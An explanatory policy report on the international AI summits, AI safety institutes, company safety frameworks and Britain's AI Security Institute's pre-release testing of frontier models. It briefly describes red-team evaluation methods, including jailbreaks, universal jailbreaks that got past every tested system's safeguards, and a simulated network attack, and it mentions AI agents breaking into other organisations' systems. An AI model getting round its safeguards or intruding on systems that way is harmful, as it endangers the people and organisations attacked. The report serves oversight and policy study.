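# AI safety institutes and the informal results of international AI summits

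## AI summits, safety institutes and what happens on the sidelines

At the international AI summits, heads of government, ministers, technology companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of advanced AI. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates will host the next two. For each summit, governments negotiate and publicly endorse a text called a communiqué or declaration.

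Around the summits, several governments also founded AI safety institutes, state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The institutes formed a network, scientists wrote a joint report on the evidence, and researchers from rival countries met unofficially. A side arrangement is an agreement, institution, project or working relationship that people made around a summit but did not set out in the communiqué.

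### The summit series

According to Mohanty and Bharadwaj's *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed policymakers to take up the risks of AI. The UK responded with a summit at Bletchley Park on a narrow subject. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* announced talks on the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development". A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The summit was also small, with about 150 representatives attending over two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

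The agenda then widened. The Seoul hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists five themes for the Paris summit. Preparations for Paris were also much larger, with more than 800 people in preparatory groups and some 100 events around the world beforehand. India chose a Sanskrit motto about the welfare of all, which opens the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

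| Summit | Date | Host | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Risks of frontier AI and joint action against them |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Safety, innovation, inclusivity |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Public service AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
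| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
| United Arab Emirates | 2028 (planned) | United Arab Emirates | – |

The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi to lead UAE delegation* gives 16 to 20 February as the dates of the whole New Delhi event, while the heading of the declaration gives 18 and 19 February. The Geneva dates and motto come from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the Emirati plans from Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). Summits cost little compared with the institutions governments have built around them. Geneva should cost about CHF6 million to stage, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland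 sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, while Britain set aside some £100 million for its institute.

### What a safety institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the standard early description, is now historical. It examined the British, American and Japanese institutes as they stood in autumn 2024. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both changed their emphasis along with their names. At the start, all three were technical bodies inside government, with mandates limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate.

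The institutes' work fell into research, standards and cooperation. Research was mostly experiments on existing models, along with grants and partnerships for outside scientists. As the study defines them, standards covered guidelines and test procedures that companies or other agencies might adopt, and cooperation meant linking governments, companies and academics at home and abroad. Testing models was part of all three, since a good test gives researchers data, standard-setters a benchmark and governments a concrete project to work on together.

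A regulator has the legal power to demand documents, order changes and punish a firm that refuses. The European Union's AI Office does much of what the institutes do and takes part in their meetings, but it has legal powers under the EU's AI Act, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj point out, and AISI has none. If British testers find that a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, they can tell the developer and ministers, but they cannot forbid the release.

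Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute's place in government helped it to negotiate access with companies, because a company that refused a request risked a law later. This is a guess about companies' motives, though a reasonable one. If it is right, institutes have less leverage when a government makes clear that it does not intend to legislate. The same study also presents the institutes' lack of powers as partly an advantage, because a small expert body that cannot grant licences or levy fines needs less procedure, makes fewer political enemies and can keep up with a field that changes every few months. Critics argued that an institute that depends on companies for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, which may bias its judgement.

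### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. By May 2024 the British institute had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, could carry out a long series of steps on their own, and could resist "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. For example, the institute's staff might want to know how much a new model that its developer plans to release next month would help an attacker break into a computer network.

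Safety institutes first need pre-release access, which is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before the public can use it. The terms of that permission determine much of what the testers can learn. Testers using an ordinary account meet the same refusals and filters as a customer. If they get a version with its safeguards switched off, they can measure the model's underlying abilities, which matters because somebody may later find a way past the safeguards. The length of access also matters, since a few days is enough to run existing tests but hardly enough to invent new ones.

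The testers then choose the tasks. Some may be exam questions about software flaws. Testers learn more from practical exercises, in which they build a closed practice network with a known weakness, hide a short piece of text on one of its machines and instruct the model to find it. They want tasks that range from those a beginner finishes in minutes to those that take an expert days, because a test that every model passes or every model fails doesn't show how the models differ.

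A model may fail a test simply because the instructions were unclear, it had no means of running code, or it reached a limit on the number of steps. Testers therefore try to bring out its full ability, which specialists call elicitation, by rewriting the instructions, supplying software tools and running each task many times. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and an attacker may need only one success. Success proves that the model has the ability, so it is stronger evidence than failure, which may only mean that the testers gave up too early.

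Scoring is easy in this example because a program can check whether the model found the hidden text. AISI has released a software framework, Inspect, that anyone can use to run such tests. Advice about biology is harder to score because experts have to grade the answers against a scheme agreed beforehand. The most useful comparison is often between people who had the model's help and people who did not.

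Finally, the testers write a report on which tasks the model solved, in how many attempts, with which tools and safeguards, and how sure they are of the results. The developer and government officials may read all of it. The public may get a summary or nothing, because a detailed account of a weakness would help people exploit it. Araujo and colleagues write that passing or failing such a test should lead to actions decided in advance. An institute without regulatory powers cannot impose those actions, so the value of its report depends on how the developer or a minister responds.

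### From treaty to working relationship

Governments can record their agreements in several forms, which differ in whom they bind and who can read them. A treaty is the strongest because it binds the states that ratify it under international law, and they normally publish the text. None of the four summits held so far produced one. At the time of the Bletchley summit, the Council of Europe was separately negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and some of the countries at the summit welcomed that effort.

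A communiqué is only politically binding on the governments that endorse it. No court can enforce it, though other governments and the press can criticize a government that breaks its word. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration 2026*, a draft of the New Delhi text, refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The finished communiqué is public, but governments negotiate it in private. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft for the Paris summit, has "XX" in place of the number of participating countries and a marking that limits its circulation.

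A chair's statement is the host's own account of a discussion, and participants have not necessarily agreed to its wording. Britain published its summaries of the Bletchley round tables, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document", so even the host kept some distance from them. Such statements can still matter. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), another chair's statement from Bletchley, named ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as supporters of joint work on testing. But in it, governments only "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in testing. Britain's overall summary of the summit, published the same day, made the promise sound firmer than it was by reporting that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing"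 before release.

A statement of intent is a public declaration of what governments hope to do, and it binds them politically at most. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network". Descriptions of the statement soon became stronger. The UK government announced that the agreement had committed nations to work together to launch the network, and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that the statement "establishes" it.

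A memorandum of understanding is narrower and usually more practical. Two ministries or institutes, or an institute and a company, write down what they will exchange and who will do the work. These memoranda are rarely enforceable in court, but they give named officials a task and permission to spend time on it. The parties may publish the memorandum or issue only a press release about it.

The least formal results are working relationships that nobody has written down. Two testing teams might compare methods by phone, or an official on loan to a foreign institute might keep in touch after going home. These relationships bind no one, and outsiders learn of them only if a participant talks. Useful contacts may therefore leave no record, and the accounts that exist come mostly from people who have reason to think their own efforts worthwhile.

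In a Track 2 dialogue, a form of unofficial diplomacy, scientists or former officials from different countries meet and speak for themselves. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials also attend, usually in a personal capacity. Participants can try out an idea that their governments would not yet put forward, and the governments can disown it if it goes badly. A joint statement commits only the people who signed it, and participants often agree to keep the rest of the conversation private.

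### How close to the summit

Whether something happened on the sidelines of a summit is a matter of degree. Britain launched its institute at Bletchley as the host's own contribution, and the chair's statement on testing mentions the launch. The United States announced its institute in the same month. South Korea pledged one while hosting the Seoul summit, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. All three were national decisions that ministers chose to announce while the world's press was present.

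The network of institutes was more closely tied to the official text. In the Seoul Declaration, which the UK government published, leaders welcomed the statement of intent to form the network and attached it as an annex. At Bletchley, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa, which had little to do with the negotiations there over frontier risk. The EU's AI Office and the American institute agreed to cooperate outside the summits, at the EU–US Trade and Technology Council in April 2024.

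Whether an institute was set up at a summit or away from one does not show whether the summit caused it. Mohanty and Bharadwaj report the phrase "Bletchley effect" for how institutes in the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU followed the British one. The phrase fits Japan, since Araujo and colleagues also found a strong influence from the British process, even though Japan set up its institute between summits. It fits the EU less well, because European work on an institution to govern AI went back to 2021 and depended on the AI Act. Even the British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced, with £100 million in funding, in April 2023. The summit gave that body a new name and foreign partners, but it is harder to say whether it would have developed the same way without a summit.

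It is unclear whether these side arrangements have mattered more than the declarations. The fairest measure available is what people did after making a promise: the bodies they founded, the money they spent, the tests they ran and the decisions they changed. This measure somewhat favours the institutes, because running tests is their job, whereas a declaration may be useful because it gets governments that distrust one another to describe a danger in the same words. The institutes may also have needed the declarations, if only as permission to talk to each other. A comparison has to establish both what an arrangement produced and how much of that would have happened without the summit.

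## What the summit declarations promised and what followed

Judged by their verbs, the four summit declarations promised little, and they contained almost no dates, sums of money or reporting duties that would let an outsider check the results. Diplomats choose the verbs in a communiqué carefully because they determine how much a government has taken on. If governments "commit" to a measure, others can later ask whether they carried it out. If they "support" or "welcome" it, they have given their approval and little else, and if they "note" it, they have only acknowledged that it exists.

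### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, and New Zealand joined a year later. The original 28 included the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because the models do not act as people intend. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. This description of the danger is the most substantial part of the text, and agreement on it was unusual among governments with such different interests.

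The promises are softer. Governments "resolve" to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of scientific research and keep up a global dialogue. They plan to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and then develop policies in each country, including tools for safety testing and more expertise in the public sector. Each government can do this according to its own circumstances and laws. Companies are under even less pressure, since governments only "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The only date in the text is 2024, when the governments expect to meet again.

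Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, as promised. Some of the scientific work also followed, most visibly the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley. The promise about national policies is nearly impossible to assess, because no government had to report what it had done and the EU was already well advanced with its AI Act before the summit.

The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders' text from the second summit, lists ten countries and the EU, far fewer than the first summit's declaration. The list does not include China, India, Brazil or any African country. The leaders "support" efforts to create or expand safety institutes, "strive" to promote cooperation between them, and "welcome" the separate statement of intent on a network of institutes. They "recognize the particular responsibility" of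 companies that build frontier AI, and "note" the promises that the companies had made the same day. The remaining paragraphs mostly state general aims, such as inclusivity and cooperation with companies, academics and civil society, and one lists other bodies that work on AI, such as the G7, the OECD and the United Nations.

Ministers from a larger group of 27 countries and the EU issued a second text in Seoul the next day. They took on the harder task of working out thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced. The British government said that countries would develop proposals for discussion before the French summit. This was the closest governments came in Seoul to setting themselves a deadline on anything substantive, and they missed it. The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds.

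### Paris and New Delhi

The first list of signatories to the Paris statement had 61 names, including France, India and China but neither the United States nor Britain, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. The French broadcaster also reported two concrete results, an observatory of AI's energy use under the International Energy Agency and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI. The statement's more concrete parts had little to do with the dangers that governments had described at Bletchley. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories say that they have "launched concrete actions to advance the public interest" and to narrow digital divides. They were vaguer on safety. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quotes a passage in which they "underline the need for a global reflection" on a long list of questions that includes safety, sustainable development, gender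 equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

Some observers approved of the change, or at least saw a purpose in it. An analysis on eTrade for all, a site about digital trade and development, described the statement as the end of a "Bletchley AI safety narrative" and noted that it gave more weight to jobs, consumer protection and market concentration. These are real problems, and for many of the 61 signatories they are more immediate than the loss of control over a frontier model. But governments moved on before they had solved the earlier problem. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that the organisers "excised" risk rather than just giving it a lower priority. Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, at events that the participating organisations had hastily arranged themselves.

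The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, but their stated reasons were nearly opposite. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off". Britain said it wanted a more definite text. Worthy News' *Britain, US Decline To Sign AI Accord Over ‘Global Governance’ Worries* cites its concern about global governance, and the government's spokesperson said the declaration offered too little practical clarity on that subject and did not properly address harder questions of national security. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* treats both refusals as part of a growing "Atlantic rift" over regulation, which fits the American objection but not Britain's stated one. Some commentators suspected that Britain also wanted to stay close to the new American administration,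 which the British government denied.

The wording cannot have surprised either government. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note dated 4 February, six days before the summit opened, asked the member states' ambassadors to approve the statement as a non-binding instrument. Officials do most of the negotiating before the summit, where leaders mainly decide whether to sign.

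A year later in New Delhi, nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and Britain, as well as China. The text had changed more than the American position. The Indian hosts built it around access to AI, skills, science and economic growth, and governments mostly took note of voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign because the declaration did not require it to accept any. Neither the American nor the British government has explained in detail why it changed its mind, but the most likely reason is that the hosts asked less of signatories.

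| Declaration | Endorsed by | Main undertaking on safety | Deadline, money or reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | "Resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks and support a research network | Expectation of a meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | "Support" safety institutes; "note" company commitments | Expectation of a third summit, in France |
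| Paris, February 2025 | 61 on the first list, without the US and Britain | "Underline the need for a global reflection" that includes safety | No deadline or budget for safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Close to 90 countries and organisations, with the US and Britain | Voluntary guidelines and principles | No binding duty |

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company promises that leaders noted in Seoul, were much more exact than the leaders' own promises. Sixteen companies signed them at the summit, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Zhipu AI signed even though the Chinese government did not sign the leaders' declaration at the same summit.

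Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the French summit. The framework had to explain how the company would assess its models before and during training and before release. It also had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. One threshold might be a model's ability to give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company then had to describe the tests that would show whether a model was close to a threshold, the safeguards it would add, and what it would do if they were not enough. In the extreme case, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to assign people and resources to the work, report publicly on how it was carrying out the commitments, and explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in its assessments.

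This promise was easy to check because it called for a public document by a set date. About twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed had published a framework around the time of the Paris summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies before the Seoul summit, so those were not a result of the commitments. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs during the Paris summit or in the ten days before it, which strongly suggests that they were responding to the deadline. xAI met the deadline with only a draft. The remaining signatories missed it or produced documents that fell short of a full framework, and they faced no penalty.

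The published frameworks were poor by the standards of older industries. In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French organisation that works on risk management, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from fields where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or at what level of capability it would pause development, and companies did not search systematically for dangers that were not yet on their lists. The standard is harsh, since aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents to learn from and AI developers have had a few years. But the reviewers also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best practices already present among the twelve frameworks, so much of the gap does not come from a lack of known methods.

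The promise of openness also led to a dispute. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March but published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google answered that it was keeping to its public commitments. The Seoul text does not say how soon after a release a company must report, so both sides could find some support in it, and nobody had the job of deciding between them.

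The largest weakness is that each company writes its own thresholds and can rewrite them. OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must announce the change publicly and first check that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk. The reasoning is understandable, because one company's caution cannot keep the world safe if a careless rival sells the same capability. But under the Seoul text, a risk beyond the threshold was meant to be intolerable, and it does not become more tolerable because a competitor has already taken it. By 2026, the strength of the promise not to deploy a dangerous model therefore depended on each company's current policy.

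The company commitments announced in New Delhi were much narrower. Developers promised to share aggregated data about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills, and to improve the evaluation of models in more languages and cultural settings. Critics objected that this avoids the hard questions, such as which capabilities are too dangerous to release and who should decide. The objection is fair, since neither promise could oblige a company to hold a model back. Multilingual evaluation is still relevant to safety, because developers train and test safeguards mostly in English, and a model may answer a request in another language that it would refuse in English. This matters in countries such as India, which has hundreds of millions of users who do not write in English. The New Delhi commitments could have supplemented the Seoul ones well if governments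 had also asked the companies what had become of their thresholds.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron returned to the subject on 9 November 2026, when he held a meeting of about fifty people, many of whom joined by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which relays the French presidency's account, lists leaders of eight other countries, the American Treasury Secretary, officials from the United Nations and the OECD, and executives of seven companies. The meeting followed up talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, and ended with a joint text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Heads of government and chief executives all signed this text, whereas companies and governments had signed separate documents in Seoul.

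Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, and four civil society groups, including SaferAI and LawZero, the organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI of Japan. The call was open to new endorsements, so the three countries may have joined overnight. But the nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight whose leaders attended, so somebody may have copied the list of participants. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026),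 a German agency report based on the French presidency's information, also lists six governments. Only the six on the Canadian list are therefore certain to have signed.

The versions also differ in wording. The French and Dutch versions list "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version does not include "verification", a significant omission because verification means checking whether others have kept their promises.

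The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would be useful because companies now report their tests in different ways, so outsiders can rarely compare the results. The text also "recognize[s] the role" that the Network, the group of government institutes, can play in this work, but it does not assign the Network or any other body to run the repository.

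Developers made their own promises to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use goes further than a promise about releases, since a model can do harm inside a company before any customer has seen it. The companies were more cautious about outside testing. They promised to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which a company can read as permission to carry on as before. They did no more than "acknowledge" the risk from people who remove the safeguards from openly published models.

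Governments commit to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. They recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. All signatories promise to share information about incidents and build early warning systems, but they commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The Paris Call sets no deadline and no penalty for ignoring it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported the same gap in the French presidency's communiqué. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, adds that the signatories set no shared risk limits, which means that the task ministers gave themselves in Seoul was still unfinished two and a half years later. She also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the call lacked enforcement power. In some respects the call is weaker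 than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had a deadline and required each company to say at what point it would stop.

Several absences limit the call further. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. According to dpa-AFX, the list of participants included no official EU representatives, although the EU has the most developed AI law of any signatory's home region. A common evaluation framework that excludes two of the largest developers and the two leading AI powers would not be common in any useful sense, whatever its technical merits.

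Some governments did indicate a next step. According to Libnanews, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise and said he would make AI a leading subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to oversight. The call is too recent to judge whether it will be followed through. A fair early test would be whether the public repository exists and contains results from more than one company when governments meet in Geneva in June 2027.

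### What a declaration can achieve

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made the general case against such declarations in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He said the Paris Call "will never work" without regulators and people to follow up, though he had no objection to its contents. Voluntary promises had not worked before, he argued, and much of the history since Bletchley supports him.

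The best defence of a summit declaration is that it settles what governments will discuss, gives officials a task they can point to and helps a ministry justify spending money on it. It is not meant to force anyone to act. A civil servant who wants three more staff to work with a foreign testing team is in a stronger position if the head of government has publicly supported such work. The UK government described the purpose of the Bletchley summit in similarly modest terms, as identifying "next steps" for the safe development of frontier AI.

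The evidence for this reply is uneven. Declarations have shaped the agenda, but the host of the next summit can change it, as France did in 2025. Loss of control was in the Bletchley text, was almost absent from the Paris statement, and came back in the Paris Call after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those break-ins probably did more to bring it back than the Bletchley wording did. The argument that declarations help officials get funds is weaker still in the British case, because the taskforce had its money months before the Bletchley declaration was signed. A declaration may have helped officials in other countries to get funds, but no summit text allocated a sum to safety.

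The argument about naming tasks is stronger, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are its best example. They made it normal for a large developer to publish a safety framework, and lawmakers then took up the idea. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for one. Legislators might have had the same idea without the Seoul summit, since three leading developers had written such policies before it. But they would have had fewer examples to work from, and more companies would have objected that the demand was unreasonable.

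The Californian law still lets companies choose their own thresholds. A company can still weaken a promise, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

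## Britain's institute and its access to unreleased models

A company that writes its own safety thresholds also decides whether its models have crossed them, unless an outsider can run the tests. Britain's AISI is the largest public body built to do this testing. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and in September 2026 the American government reportedly asked two leading developers to withhold their new models from it.

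### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of the taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 12 September lists him as head of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth wrote that month that the science department employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he started in June. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October that Britain would found an AI safety institute, and he launched it at Bletchley a week later. The taskforce became the institute, which therefore had researchers and a budget from its first day.

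The government has since put in much more than the original £100 million. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a figure of £360 million, against about $10 million this year for the American institute. The British figure apparently covers several years, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but AISI is still clearly larger and better funded. According to the AI Security Institute's website, it has over 100 technical staff, some of them former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI attracted them despite paying less than private companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

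Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, divided the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) among other departments. Responsibility for AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*. Cabinet Office spokespeople have answered for the institute since then, and the minister in charge, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet. AISI's website still places it in DSIT, as did the line under de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) when the institute posted it on 30 November.

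The young institute has changed leaders often. Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. A year later the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who had helped build the research teams as chief technology officer, stepped back for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Turnover disrupts the working relationships the institute relies on, although Leung kept an advisory role.

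### What the new name changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. He announced the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and were not looking into freedom of speech.

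Some of the work did change. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office to study problems such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. It also planned to work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. But Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and it had studied chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks from the start.

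The renaming was mostly a change of presentation. Kyle wrote in his *Letter AI Security Institute* to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so AISI would not study only criminals and hostile states. AISI went on to lead a research fund on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* valued the fund at over £15 million. The institute also kept studying how chatbots persuade people, which is not a narrow security topic. The new name came days after Vice President Vance, in Paris, had attacked excessive regulation. Ministers may well have wanted a name that the new American administration would find easier to accept, though Kyle did not give this as a reason.

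### Voluntary testing after Bletchley

The institute's access to unreleased models goes back to the chair's statement on testing from the Bletchley summit. The statement's backers agreed that someone outside the company developing a frontier model should test it for serious dangers before and after release, and that governments should make sure this happened. China took part in the summit but did not back the statement.

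The statement was not binding, and a company could support it in good faith while still refusing every specific request. It did not specify how long before a release the testers would get a model, whether they could switch off its safeguards, or what a developer had to do if the testers found something dangerous.

The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers wanted to know which tests AISI planned, how long they would take and what would happen if a model did badly. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their forthcoming models, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. The companies had practical reasons to hesitate, since giving an outside body access to an unreleased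 model creates another way for it to leak, and a test that overruns may delay a launch. AISI's first published results, in May 2024, covered models that the public could already use.

Access became routine over the following year without any new law. By the end of 2024 AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a few organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models.

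Fear of a British law can't have been the main reason for giving AISI access, although Araujo and colleagues suspected fear of regulation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the party then won the election. But in December 2025, LabourList's opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* complained that the government had still not introduced a bill. Anthropic still gave AISI its next major model a few months later.

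The testers' findings were also useful to companies, which would rather learn of a hole in their safeguards from a government laboratory before a launch than from a criminal afterwards. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities in developers' models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report gives a rough measure of how much safeguards have improved. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", which works on almost any subject. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the search took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, about 40 times as long. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. Developers deserve much of the credit for the improvement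 because they built the safeguards, and nobody has shown how much of it came from AISI's findings.

### Three evaluations of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic let AISI test a preview of Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. Its staff tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Such an exercise is much harder than a set of separate puzzles because errors accumulate. If a model managed each step 95% of the time and could not retry, it would complete all 32 in only about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²).

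Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ten attempts are too few to measure how reliable the model is, since three successes are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A simulated network also can't show how the model would fare against security staff who notice an intruder and respond.

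AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and ministers used them at once. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports an open letter of 15 April in which Liz Kendall, the secretary of state then responsible for AISI, warned business leaders that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model the institute had assessed. She asked company boards to discuss the risk regularly and rehearse their response to an attack. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, went further and described the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure, but an exercise on a practice network isn't enough to establish this.

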